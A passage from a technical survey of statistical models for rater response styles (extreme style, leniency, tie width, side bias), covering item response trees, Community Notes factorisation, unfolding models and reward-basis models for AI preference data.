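P(upper half) = σ(q_j + b_i − t_1)

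P(end category, given the half) = σ(x_i − t_2).

The probability of a 4 is the product of the two, and t_1 and t_2 set the difficulty of each decision. In practice, t_2 can differ between the halves. The order of the decisions is logical and may not match how raters think. Longer scales allow several trees. Some researchers start with the choice between the middle and everything else, while others start with the direction. Tutz and colleagues object that nobody observes these decisions, so it can be hard to say which tree is appropriate.

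Trees separate direction from intensity more strictly than the nominal model does. Suppose the three thresholds of a four-point scale are −1, 0 and 1, and q_j + b_i = 1. A rater with no extreme style picks the upper half 83 percent of the time. In the nominal model, an extreme style of 2 raises this to 92 percent and a style of −2 lowers it to 75 percent. Style multiplies the weights of both end categories by the same factor, which changes the weight of a 4 far more than that of a 1 because a 4 was already more likely. In a tree, the probability of picking the upper half stays at 83 percent whatever the style.

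This choice can change a conclusion. *Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,863 students in Costa Rica with 3,389 in Malaysia on nine four-point questions about how hard they work at mathematics. The Malaysian students used the end categories less. The table shows how far their estimated work ethic was below that of the Costa Rican students, in standard deviations of the Costa Rican group.

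| Model | Estimated gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for style | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Response tree | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| Nominal response model | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.11 |

The tree model fitted best, but Schoenmakers and colleagues advise choosing a model based on what an extreme response style is, as well as on fit. If the style only affects how strongly people express a view, the tree model is the better description. They picked these two countries because the models disagreed about them, so the example shows that the choice can matter, but not how often it does. Their simulations suggest that using the wrong model reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

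The simplest tree attributes the whole difference between a 3 and a 4 to style. This is a serious weakness, because a rater who gives good answers a 3 and brilliant ones a 4 is using the scale as intended. Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, call the result a mimicry effect, because the estimated style partly reproduces the trait. It occurs when scores fall mostly in one half of the scale. An extreme style predicts both 1s and 4s, while enthusiasm predicts 4s but not 1s, so the two predict almost the same thing when nearly all the scores are 3s and 4s.

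In one questionnaire, the simple tree put the variance of the extreme style at 5.74 and its correlation with the trait at 0.41. Merhof (2024), in *Improving the Measurement and Understanding of Response Process Heterogeneity by IRTree Modeling*, reports that another analysis gave a variance of 4.02 and a correlation of 0.19. The remedy is to let content influence the intensity decisions too. For the upper half, the formula becomes

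P(end category) = σ(x_i + α(q_j + b_i) − t_2),

with a minus sign before α for the lower half. The extra term did no harm in Merhof's simulations when it was unnecessary. Even the simple tree ranked people on the trait almost correctly, so the mimicry mainly misleads researchers who want to study the habits themselves. Ratings of AI outputs are often lopsided, as the many 7s in the OpenAI data show, and a developer who uses a simple tree to find raters with an extreme style may end up with a list of enthusiastic ones.

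### Classes of raters

Mixture models assume that raters belong to a small number of classes, each with its own thresholds. If a share π_c of raters belongs to class c, the probability of all of rater i's scores is

Σ_c π_c × Π_j P(r_ij, given q_j, b_i and the thresholds of class c).

The product is over the responses the rater scored, and the sum is over the classes. According to Henninger, such models have consistently yielded one class of moderate respondents and one of extreme respondents.

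Suppose half of all raters have thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the other half, the extreme class, have thresholds of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. A rater who gives a 5 to a response with a latent value of zero has a 97 percent probability of belonging to the extreme class, because its members are 33 times as likely to give that rating. If the same rater then gives a 3 to each of two other responses at zero, the probability falls to 37 percent. The model weights its correction by these probabilities, so it doesn't have to assign each rater to a single class.

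Schoenmakers and colleagues object that the model ignores differences in how strong the habit is among people within a class. Tutz and colleagues add that nobody knows the number of classes in advance, and that going from two classes to three can change every estimate. It can also be hard to tell what distinguishes the classes, which is the most serious difficulty for preference data. If the analyst lets both the quality of responses and the thresholds differ between classes, a class may consist of people who share a viewpoint. If only the thresholds can differ, people with strong but opposite opinions may end up together in the extreme class.

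### Where a viewpoint goes

Except for mixtures that let quality vary by class, the models so far give each response one quality shared by all raters. In the Rasch model, the version with rater thresholds, and the model of Tutz and colleagues, we can take a rater's log-odds of giving a 5 rather than a 4 to response j and subtract the same log-odds for response l. The rater's leniency, thresholds and style all cancel, leaving q_j − q_l. Under these models, every rater must therefore agree on which response is better and by how much.

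If raters actually have positions, a model without the term u_i v_j has to account for it in other ways. When every rater scores every response, we can write it as

u_i v_j = ū v_j + v̄ u_i − ū v̄ + (u_i − ū)(v_j − v̄),

where ū is the average position and v̄ is the average leaning. The part ū v_j differs only between responses, so the model adds it to their quality. The part v̄ u_i differs only between raters and becomes leniency or severity. The part ū v̄ is a constant. The last product is left in the residuals, the differences between the actual and the predicted ratings.

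Suppose half the raters are at u = 1 and half at u = −1, nobody has a response style, and all responses are equally good. Three quarters of the responses lean right (v = 1) and one quarter lean left (v = −1), so v̄ is 0.5. The raters at u = 1 get an estimated leniency of 0.5, with residuals of 0.5 on right-leaning responses and −1.5 on left-leaning ones. The raters at u = −1 get an estimated leniency of −0.5, and their residuals have the opposite signs. When the corrected scores are averaged across raters, all responses look equally good and the disagreement is no longer visible. If two thirds of the raters were at u = 1, ū would be 1/3, and right-leaning responses would appear 0.67 better than left-leaning ones even after the severity correction.

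More flexible scale terms don't solve this. They can absorb part of the residuals, since ratings that reflect a strong position resemble ratings that reflect an extreme style. Mignemi and colleagues include a term for each combination of rater and subject, but they draw these terms independently and interpret a large variance as inconsistency. A rater who applies the same viewpoint to every response could therefore count as inconsistent.

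Examining the residuals before discarding them as noise can still reveal the viewpoint. In the example, raters on the same side have identical residuals, while raters on opposite sides have residuals of equal size and opposite signs. Random errors wouldn't produce that pattern, and a model that also estimates raters' positions can use it to do so.

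## Estimating raters' positions with a term for style

A model can estimate each rater's position, u_i, together with their response style. The pattern that remains in the residuals after a severity correction then becomes evidence about u_i. How well this works depends on which styles the model includes, because the estimate of u_i tends to absorb any style that has no term of its own.

### How Community Notes divides up a rating

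The factor model behind Community Notes predicts a rating as c + b_i + q_j + u_i v_j, so its only term for a habit is the leniency b_i. Wojcik and colleagues coded a "helpful" rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and looked for the values that minimise

Σ (r_ij − predicted r_ij)² + 0.15 (c² + Σ b_i² + Σ q_j²) + 0.03 (Σ u_i² + Σ v_j²).

The first sum measures the prediction errors, and the rest are penalties on large estimates. The penalty on leniency and quality is five times as heavy as the one on position and leaning. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they thought promoting a bad note was worse than missing a good one. The model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, so a note gets a high q_j only if raters with different positions find it helpful. In the original version, a note needed a quality of at least 0.40 to earn the "helpful" label.

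The same imbalance affects the raters. Suppose a rater has no position but rates every note 0.2 too high, and all the notes they see have a leaning of 0.5. The model can explain the extra 0.2 by leniency, position or both. Setting the derivatives of the formula to zero gives u_i = 5 × 0.5 × b_i. Ignoring a slight overall shrinkage, the estimated leniency is then 0.089 and the estimated position is 0.222, which adds 0.222 × 0.5 = 0.111 to every rating. The model therefore attributes 56 percent of the extra 0.2 to position, although all of it comes from leniency. With equal penalties, it would attribute 20 percent to position.

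Rating notes with different leanings prevents most of this error. If the rater sees ten notes, five with a leaning of 0 and five with a leaning of 1, the estimates are 0.194 for leniency and 0.006 for position, because someone with a real position would have rated the two groups differently. The risk is therefore greatest for people who see notes from only one side. This was a realistic worry on Twitter. Wojcik and colleagues report that most ratings came from people who came across a note during normal use of the app, and that followers of a post's author were more likely to rate notes on it. The median rater had rated only eight notes.

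The algorithm also applies a cruder correction after a first fit. It compares each rater's early ratings with the labels the notes received and drops raters who matched fewer than 66 percent. Together with a similar rule for people who write notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. The matching rule uses raw ratings, so it does not adjust for b_i. Suppose a severe rater judges seven notes that end up labelled helpful and three labelled not helpful, and rates only the best three as helpful. The rater matches six of the ten labels, so the algorithm drops them, even though they never rated a note labelled not helpful above one labelled helpful.

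In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the Community Notes algorithm with realistic raters and notes. They found that it is highly sensitive to rater bias and suppresses a substantial fraction of truly helpful notes.

### A quality sensitivity for each rater

Once the standard model has accounted for leniency and position, it gives every rater the same influence on a note's quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, change this with one extra number per rater, written here as φ_i:

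r_ij = c + b_i + φ_i q_j + u_i v_j + e_ij.

The new term, the rater's quality sensitivity, measures how strongly their ratings respond to quality. It can't be negative, and the standard model is the special case in which it equals 1 for everyone.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first estimates the other quantities with every φ_i fixed. It then subtracts c, b_i and u_i v_j from each rating and finds the slope of each rater's remainders against the estimated qualities. The new φ_i is that slope, pulled somewhat towards 1 by a penalty. The estimates settled within five rounds.

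In the next round, raters with a higher sensitivity φ_i count for more in the estimate of a note's quality. For example, if the remainder is 0.4 for a rater with φ = 1 and 0 for a rater with φ = 0.5, a plain average puts the note's quality at 0.2. The new model multiplies each remainder by the rater's φ_i, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the squared sensitivities, which gives (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.32.

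Including φ_i helps with acquiescence, which b_i alone doesn't fully correct. Someone who calls every note helpful gets a high b_i, and subtracting it leaves a remainder near zero for every note. These near-zero remainders still lower the average for good notes and raise it for bad ones. If nine attentive raters leave remainders of 0.4 and one such person leaves 0, the average falls to 0.36. An indiscriminate rater's remainders don't vary with a note's quality, so φ_i drops and those remainders affect the average less.

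Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 44.99 million ratings that 412,381 raters gave to 365,431 notes in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most sensitivities were near the standard value of 1, with 0.79 at the 10th percentile and 1.21 at the 90th. To test whether the differences between raters were real, the researchers split each rater's ratings at random into two halves and calculated a slope from each. Among raters with at least 20 ratings, the two slopes had a correlation of 0.41. The correlation was 0.33 for those with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for those with 500 or more, so sensitivity is a stable trait but hard to measure in occasional raters.

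The practical gain is that the model needs fewer ratings to estimate a note's quality. Goyal and colleagues took notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, estimated their quality from random samples of 10 to 160 of those ratings, and compared each model's estimates with the same model's estimate from later data. The new model matched the standard model's accuracy at 20, 40 or 80 ratings with 26 to 30 percent fewer ratings, and its accuracy at 160 with 40 percent fewer. But a model that settles quickly on a wrong answer would also do well on this test. In synthetic data with known qualities, where 30 percent of raters ignored quality, the extra term cut the squared error from 0.194 to 0.143. The simulation drew ratings from much the same equation as the model uses, so this result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

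#### The alternatives that Goyal and colleagues rejected

Statisticians often give more weight to observers with smaller errors. Goyal and colleagues rejected this because it would give extra influence to strict partisans, whose ratings are so predictable that u_i v_j explains nearly all of them and leaves little error. It would also give extra influence to someone who always says "helpful", because b_i explains that person's ratings almost perfectly. On the real data, these weights rose sharply with distance from the centre, whereas φ_i had a correlation of only −0.075 with that distance.

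They also decided against a second viewpoint dimension. They argued that one dimension explains most political disagreement and that more would mostly fit noise, since a typical rater scores under 1 percent of the notes. Their own results make this argument less convincing. The table gives the mean squared error on ratings the models hadn't seen.

| | One viewpoint dimension | Two viewpoint dimensions |
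|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| With quality sensitivity | 0.079 | 0.069 |

A second dimension reduced the error by about 13 percent and quality sensitivity by about 3 percent. There is some evidence for the worry about noise in the case of new notes. When notes had only ten ratings each, the standard model's quality estimates were further from their later values with two dimensions than with one.

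In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the standard model to 212.9 million ratings and also found that a second dimension improved prediction, while a third added little. They interpret the first as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those near the centre of the second dimension and 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. The notes furthest from the centre had low estimated quality whether the model used one dimension or two, so some may simply be less helpful. But a model with one dimension cannot represent the support they received from raters at one end of the second.

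This matters for φ_i because a viewpoint missing from the model can look like insensitivity to quality. If a rater's views on institutions often lead them to reject notes that most people find helpful, and the model has no dimension for those views, the slope of their remainders falls and they lose influence for holding a minority opinion. Split-half stability doesn't rule this out, since opinions are stable too. Goyal and colleagues checked that sensitivity stayed stable after controlling for position, but they controlled only for position on the single dimension they had fitted.

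#### Sensitivity as a measure of scale use

Quality sensitivity, φ_i, also lets us detect a stretched scale. A rater who doubles every difference has ratings of 2q_j + 2u_i v_j, so both φ_i and the estimated position double. Dividing the estimated position by φ_i recovers the real one, but only if raters care equally about quality. If a rater has φ = 0.5 and an estimated position of 1, two explanations predict the same ratings. The rater may have a midpoint response style that halves every difference, in which case their real position is 2, or they may use the scale normally, have a real position of 1 and care half as much about quality.

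Letting φ_i vary also confounds sensitivity with position. If we subtract 0.2u_i from each rater's sensitivity and add 0.2q_j to each note's leaning, the predictions don't change, because the two extra products cancel. Two raters at u = 2 and u = −2, both with φ = 1, would now have sensitivities of 0.6 and 1.4, and one side would appear to have better judgment than the other. The penalty that pulls φ_i towards 1 discourages this. In the real fit, the average sensitivities on the two sides were 0.976 and 1.009, so neither side appeared much more sensitive than the other.

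### Unfolding models with response styles

In all these versions, a rater on the right likes a response more the further right it leans. But low scores often have two opposite causes. Liu and Chalmers (2018), in *Fitting item response unfolding models to Likert-scale data using mirt in R*, give the example of a survey statement that capital punishment is necessary but regrettable. Both opponents and the strongest supporters of capital punishment disagree with this statement. Similarly, one person may mark down an AI's medical advice for being too cautious and another for being too bold.

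The generalized graded unfolding model, the most widely used model of this kind, adds the two kinds of rejection together. If the only answers are accept and reject, all items are equally discriminating and d = u_i − v_j, its simplest form is

P(accept) = A / (A + R), where A = e^t (e^d + e^(2d)) and R = 1 + e^(3d).

The first part of R dominates when the rater is far to the left of the response, and the second when the rater is far to the right. The constant t sets how readily raters accept responses. With t = 2, a rater accepts a response at their own position 88 percent of the time, one at a distance of 2 about 53 percent of the time, and one at a distance of 4 about 12 percent.

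A lenient rater now looks like a rater who is close to the response. A lenient rater with t = 4 accepts a response at a distance of 2 about 89 percent of the time, almost the same rate as an ordinary rater located at the response. A second response can separate them. If the first response and the ordinary rater are at 0, and the second response and the lenient rater are at 2, the lenient rater accepts the second response 98 percent of the time and the ordinary rater accepts it 53 percent of the time.

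On a scale with more categories, other habits distort positions differently. Suppose people without a habit give a 4 to responses within one unit of their position, a 3 to those within two, a 2 to those within three, and a 1 to anything further away. Four raters score three responses, which are located at −1, 0 and 1. We then look for rater positions that could explain the scores if nobody had a habit.

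| Rater | True position | Scores | Positions that fit the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | Above 1 and up to 2 |
| Very lenient | 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Beyond 4 or beyond −4 |
| Extreme response style | 2 | 1, 4, 4 | None |

The lenient partisan looks like a perfect moderate. The moderate who rejects everything looks like an extremist, but the scores don't show on which side. The extreme rater's scores are inconsistent, because no position is both more than three units from −1 and within one unit of 0. An unfolding model could therefore detect an extreme response style that the factor model would absorb into u_i.

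Real answers are noisier, so the contradiction is harder to see. Tendeiro (2016), in *The lz(p)* Person-Fit Statistic in an Unfolding Model Context*, simulated raters with both habits and tested a statistic that flags unlikely answer patterns. It detected a midpoint response style fairly well and an extreme one less well, which is a reason to include the extreme style in the model rather than rely on poor fit to reveal it.

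Liu and Wang (2019), in *A General Unfolding IRT Model for Multiple Response Styles*, do this with scoring functions, fixed category weights like those in the nominal response model. Using the same symbols as for that model, the general form is

P(r_ij = k) ∝ W_k(u_i − v_j) × exp(X_k x_i + M_k m_i).

Here W_k is the weight that the unfolding model gives to category k at that distance, x_i is the rater's extreme style and m_i is their midpoint style. Suppose a rater with neither style would use the four categories 15, 35, 35 and 15 percent of the time for a response at a middling distance. With x_i = 2 and a weight of 1 on each end category, the figures become 38, 12, 12 and 38 percent. The style makes the rater more likely to give both 1s and 4s to responses at the same distance, which a change in the rater's position can't do.

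In Liu and Wang's simulations, the model that included response styles recovered the true values well. Ordinary unfolding models fitted to the same kind of data gave seriously biased estimates. Liu and Wang also consider people who tend to agree with everything or disagree with everything. Judging by the table above, these habits would distort estimated positions the most.

#### National pride in Britain and the United States

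In an early application, *An unfolding latent variable model for likert attitude data* (Javaras and Ripley, 2007) compared national pride among Americans and Britons to learn how background characteristics affected it after adjusting for response style. Javaras and Ripley included questions about immigration as well as national pride, because a person's response style should carry over from one topic to the other. Their model estimates a separate attitude for each topic and one style for both. Pride and views on immigration may well be related, so a less political second topic might have separated style from opinion better.

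Their simulations compared the unfolding model with Likert scoring, which adds up the answers after reversing those to unfavourable statements. Likert scoring gave biased results when the numbers of favourable and unfavourable statements differed, while the unfolding model didn't. For example, if an acquiescent person adds a point to every answer on a questionnaire with eight favourable and two unfavourable statements, their average after reversal rises by (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 points.

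#### Unfolding response trees

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, combine unfolding with response trees. In the simplest version, style still determines whether the rater uses an end category, but closeness now determines which half of the scale they use:

P(upper half) = A / (A + R).

The researchers simulated answers and fitted four models: their own, an unfolding model without styles, a response tree in which more of a trait always means more agreement, and a model with neither unfolding nor styles. Leaving out the styles made the estimates less accurate, and so did assuming the wrong relation between position and agreement, so a model with a style term still needs to get that relation right.

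The usual statistics for choosing between models often disagreed when the data contained both unfolding and styles. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) selected the right model, but the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) often selected the tree without unfolding. With a thousand respondents, the penalty for each extra parameter is 2 points under AIC and about 6.9 under BIC. An analyst who relied on BIC could conclude that people want ever more of something when they really have a favourite amount. On real personality questionnaires, the unfolding tree fitted well, gave more reasonable estimates than the other models and showed strong response styles.

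We can make this choice separately for each item. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) presents a model in which some answers can rise steadily with a person's position and others can peak in the middle, and applies it to attitudes to immigration. Preference data probably need both patterns, since hardly anyone wants a less accurate answer but many people want a less detailed one.

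### Shift and stretch from Aldrich-McKelvey scaling

Aldrich-McKelvey scaling avoids part of the problem by asking a different question. Instead of saying how much they like a response, raters say where it stands on a named dimension, such as how detailed it is from 1 to 7. They then mark their own ideal on the same scale. The model for the first task is

placement of response j by rater i = shift_i + stretch_i × v_j + error,

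and it converts the rater's own mark into a position:

u_i = (ideal_i − shift_i) / stretch_i.

Suppose three responses are really at −1, 0 and 1 on a scale of detail. Ana places them at 2, 3 and 4, and Ben places them at 3, 5 and 7. Ana's shift is 3 and her stretch is 1, while Ben's shift is 5 and his stretch is 2. If Ana marks her ideal at 4 and Ben marks his at 5, Ben seems to want more detail. Subtracting each rater's shift and dividing by their stretch puts Ana's ideal at 1 and Ben's at 0, so Ana actually wants more detail.

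The original method from the 1970s estimates the responses' positions and each rater's shift and stretch by least squares. The positions have a mean of zero and a fixed spread, because their scale would otherwise be arbitrary. A negative stretch means the rater put the responses in reverse order, perhaps because they misread the scale. The quality part of Goyal and colleagues' model has the same form, with b_i as the shift and φ_i as the stretch. But their raters judge how good a note is, so a difference in stretch can also be a difference in what people value.

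The minimum of three responses is rarely enough. If placements have a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the estimated stretch in the example has a standard error of 0.71, which is nearly as large as Ana's stretch. With nine responses, three at each position, the standard error falls to 0.41. Errors matter more when the stretch is small, because the formula divides by it. A slight error can then place a rater who uses only the middle of the scale far to one side.

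The Bayesian version treats all these quantities as uncertain and gives a range for each rater's position. It also handles missing placements and allows some raters to be noisier than others. If the analyst assumes that shifts and stretches come from a common distribution, the estimated shift and stretch for a rater with few placements will be close to the average. This prevents absurd positions, but the model then corrects only part of an unusual rater's habit.

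Both versions assume that people see the responses in the same order and with the same relative spacing. Partisans may violate this assumption by exaggerating how extreme the other side is. If Ana is on the right and places the leftmost response at 1 instead of 2, her estimated stretch rises to 1.5, her shift falls to 2.67, and her ideal of 4 converts to a position of 0.89 instead of 1. The error in this example is modest, but it makes a partisan look more moderate and would affect many people in the same way.

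### Noisy partisans in models of AI preferences

Models of AI preferences mostly use pairwise comparisons, in which a rater's leniency cancels out. Some use an older approach. In *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987) used consumers' choices between pairs of products to place consumers and products in one space. Chen and colleagues' PAL applies the same idea to AI outputs, giving each person a position but no individual temperature.

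Reward-basis models replace the ideal point with a mixture of several reward functions. With two of them, R_1 and R_2, the logit for choosing response j over response k is

[w_i1 (R_1j − R_1k) + w_i2 (R_2j − R_2k)] / t_i.

The weights w_i1 and w_i2 describe the rater's taste, and t_i is the rater's temperature. Shen and colleagues' model, in which the weights sum to 1, includes a temperature for each person. If a developer sets every t_i to 1 instead, the weights have to account for differences in temperature.

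Suppose the first reward function scores a response 2 points higher than the alternative and the second scores it 2 points lower, so the differences are (2, −2). A rater who cares only about the first reward but has a temperature of 2 chooses the response with a logit of 2/2 = 1, or 73 percent of the time. A model with a fixed temperature of 1 must find weights for which 2w_i1 − 2w_i2 = 1, and since the weights sum to 1, the only solution is 0.75 and 0.25. The model therefore mistakes noise in the rater's choices for some concern for the second reward. Conversely, a rater whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 but whose temperature is 0.5 has a logit of 2, and the model estimates their weights as 1 and 0.

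More pairs like this one would only make the model more confident in the wrong weights. Other pairs expose the mistake.

| Differences under the two rewards | True choices of the noisy partisan | Prediction for the fitted 75/25 mix |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 73% | 73% |
| (2, 2) | 73% | 88% |
| (2, 0) | 73% | 82% |
| (0, 2) | 50% | 62% |

When both rewards agree, as in the second row, any weights that sum to 1 give the same prediction. Taste then makes no difference, so the rater's accuracy on such pairs measures only temperature. The gap between 73 and 88 percent reaches two standard errors after about 35 answers. The pairs shouldn't be too easy, because even a noisy rater then makes few mistakes. If both rewards favour one response by 8, the figures are 98 and almost 100 percent.

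Once such pairs are in the data, the model can estimate the temperature without a special procedure. We drop the rule that the weights sum to 1 and fix t_i at 1 during fitting. The first row then gives 2w_i1 − 2w_i2 = 1 and the second gives 2w_i1 + 2w_i2 = 1, so the weights are 0.5 and 0. Their sum is the reciprocal of the rater's actual temperature, which is therefore 2, and their proportions show that the rater cares only about the first reward. A developer who collects only contested pairs, because they are the most informative about taste, loses the information needed for this estimate.

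The error can make a personalised system choose a response the person likes less. Suppose response A scores 3 on the first reward and 0 on the second, while response B scores 2 and 4. The partisan prefers A by 3 to 2. Under the fitted mix, A scores 2.25 and B scores 2.5, so the system picks B. The error can also make a population look less divided than it is. If there are two opposed camps and everyone has a temperature of 2, the model places the camps at 75/25 and 25/75, half as far apart as they really are.

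Agreed pairs have two weaknesses as a measure of temperature. First, a rater may be careful with recipes and careless with politics, so their accuracy on one is weak evidence of their accuracy on the other. It is therefore best to draw the agreed pairs from the same topics and lengths as the contested ones. Second, what looks like noise may be a taste that neither reward represents, such as a liking for humour. Repeating questions can help distinguish the two, because a rater whose logit is really 1 gives the same answer twice only 61 percent of the time, while a rater with a firm but unmodelled taste will be more consistent.

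### Which model suits which data

The format of the judgments limits which models can be used, and the range of responses determines whether a model can estimate a rater's response style in practice.

| Data | Suitable model | What each rater needs to have judged |
|---|---|---|
| Many contested responses with a few coarse ratings each | Factor model with leniency, and quality sensitivity for active raters | Responses that lean both ways |
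| Graded ratings of something people can have too much or too little of | Unfolding model with response styles | Responses on both sides of their position, and a second, unrelated topic |
| Placements of responses and an ideal on a named dimension | Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, preferably Bayesian | At least three responses, and preferably nine or more, spread along the dimension |
| Pairwise comparisons | Ideal-point or reward-basis model with a temperature for each rater | Pairs with well-spread midpoints, or some on which all the rewards agree |

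If acquiescence is the main concern, the wording of the questions matters more than the choice of model. Meiser and colleagues point out that a separate acquiescence factor requires reversed items. Their own questionnaire had none, so they couldn't include that factor.

In a factor model, it is worth trying a second dimension of viewpoint before giving raters different amounts of influence, because the model may otherwise treat people who disagree along the missing dimension as unreliable and reduce their influence. For graded ratings, the first decision is whether raters want more of a quality, such as detail, or prefer a particular amount. If the same raters give low scores to both the most and least detailed responses, an unfolding model is the better choice.

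Many raters supply only ten or twenty judgments, too few to estimate a personal temperature or style separately for each rater. The analyst can assume that these habits follow a common distribution across raters, so that each person's estimates start near the average and move away from it as their answers accumulate. Fixing everyone at the same value is riskier, because it makes the estimated positions of noisy raters look more certain than their answers justify. Even with the common distribution, a position based on ten comparisons is a rough guess, and the analyst can estimate the spread of opinion in the whole group far better than any one person's position.

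## Side bias, ties and stated strength in pairwise comparisons

Comparing two responses removes a rater's leniency, because b_i enters both ratings equally. Subtracting rater i's factor-model rating of response B from the rating of response A leaves

d = (q_A − q_B) + u_i (v_A − v_B).

The cancellation is complete only when people compare the responses directly. Many datasets derive comparisons from scores, and a lenient rater can reach the top of the scale. If A deserves a 7 and B a 6 on a seven-point scale, a rater who is one point too lenient gives both a 7, and the preference becomes a tie. Subtracting the scores also doesn't correct for a rater who exaggerates differences. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted a one-point gap between these scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant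 one. An annotator who doubles every difference would therefore never be recorded as having a slight preference.

A coarse rating scale can produce many ties, as results from a language-model judge show. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave both responses the same score in 59.8 percent of pairs when it scored each response separately, but declared a tie in only 3.9 percent when it compared them directly. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied although one response was better according to the reference answer, the direct comparison nearly always produced a decision, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. Most of those ties came from the scale, so they are little evidence of what the judge could distinguish.

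Even in direct comparisons, raters can favour one side of the screen, call many pairs a tie, readily choose the strongest label or answer at random.

### Side bias

A side term adds a constant pull towards the left-hand response:

P(left) = σ(side_i + d),

where d is now the value of the left response minus that of the right one. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of d but not of side_i, which makes side bias the easiest habit to tell apart from a viewpoint, as long as the developer randomises the sides and records them. A file that lists only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response has lost the information.

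If the model has no side term, a strong side bias looks like noise. For example, when one response is better by 0.9, a rater with side_i = 3 picks it 98 percent of the time if it is on the left and 11 percent of the time if it is on the right. The average is 54 percent, from which a model without a side term would estimate a difference of 0.18, a fifth of the real one.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, fitted a side bias together with each annotator's personal preferences. Their model starts from a common ranking and lets each annotator depart from it through personal deviations and a side bias. A penalty keeps both at zero unless the evidence for them is strong, because the researchers assume that most annotators are careful and share the common taste. The algorithm starts with no departures, adds the largest first, and stops where the model best predicts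 held-out comparisons.

In a test on 100 simulated raters, each with a 40 percent chance of a side bias, the Bradley-Terry version of the model got 18 percent of comparisons involving new items wrong, against 31 percent for the best method that fitted one ranking to everyone. The simulated raters also had personal tastes, so this gain doesn't show how much the side term contributed or whether the model confused side bias with personal taste.

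An earlier paper on the same model, *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016), lists the ten most side-biased annotators in a survey that asked which of two universities people would rather attend. One clicked left 148 times and right 0 times. The annotator in fourth place clicked left 253 times and right 324 times, choosing the right only 56 percent of the time, yet ranks above someone who clicked left on all 45 of their pairs. The order of the list exactly follows the gap between each annotator's left and right clicks, so people who answered more pairs tend to rank higher. The size of the estimated bias is a better basis for excluding annotators.

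### Ties

To allow for ties, we give each rater a tie width, k_i:

P(A) = σ(d − k_i)

P(B) = σ(−d − k_i),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The width is the value difference at which the rater picks the better response half the time. With k_i = 0 there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces this version to Rao and Kupper in 1967.

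Three hypothetical raters judge the same pair many times.

| Rater | d | k_i | A | B | Tie | A's share of decided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tie width | 0.5 | 0.2 | 57.4% | 33.2% | 9.4% | 63% |
| Wide tie width | 0.5 | 1.0 | 37.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 67% |
| No preference | 0 | 0.94 | 28.1% | 28.1% | 43.8% | 50% |

The first two raters have the same preference but different response habits. The second and third have nearly the same tie rate, but one prefers A and the other has no preference. Only the last column distinguishes them, and estimating it takes many answers. The difference between 67 and 50 percent reaches two standard errors after about 33 decided answers, or roughly 60 answers including ties, from one person about the same pair.

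Large-scale projects typically show each comparison only once (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). Other pairs for the same prompt are also scarce. In the HelpSteer3 training data, 97 percent of prompts had a single pair of responses (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*).

The practical substitute is to estimate d from other raters' answers and look at one rater's ties across many pairs. A rater with k_i = 1 ties 46 percent of the time when two responses are equally good and 10 percent of the time when they are 3 logits apart. The rater with no preference ties 44 percent of the time in both cases. Pairs with a large difference are therefore worth including even though their outcome is predictable. But a d estimated this way reflects the other raters' preferences. Someone who doesn't care about formatting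 will tie on pairs that differ mainly in formatting, and a model that doesn't include the rater's position will overestimate their tie width.

On average, ties are more common between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decided votes and found a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of victory. Among the closest pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1 percent.

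#### Dropping ties, splitting them or forbidding them

Analysts often drop ties and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the remaining answers. In the table, this turns the wide rater's d of 0.5 into 0.73 and the narrow rater's into 0.55, because ties take a larger share of the answers that would have gone to the losing response. The rater who ties more then looks more decisive. Under Davidson's 1970 formula, by contrast, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths. The decided answers then follow σ(d) exactly, so dropping ties does not distort d. Whether it is safe to drop ties therefore depends on which formula describes people better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that including ties shrank the smaller estimated margins, and calls the results without them a best case.

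Forbidding ties doesn't remove the habit either. If the wide rater must choose and flips a coin whenever they would have called a tie, A gets 60 percent of the answers and d appears to be 0.40, while the narrow rater's d still appears to be almost 0.50. This shrinkage makes a wide tie width look like a higher temperature. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* proves that the shrinkage affects every pair with a real difference. Its upper limit is log[(1 + e^(2k)) / (2e^k)], about 0.43 logits for k = 1.

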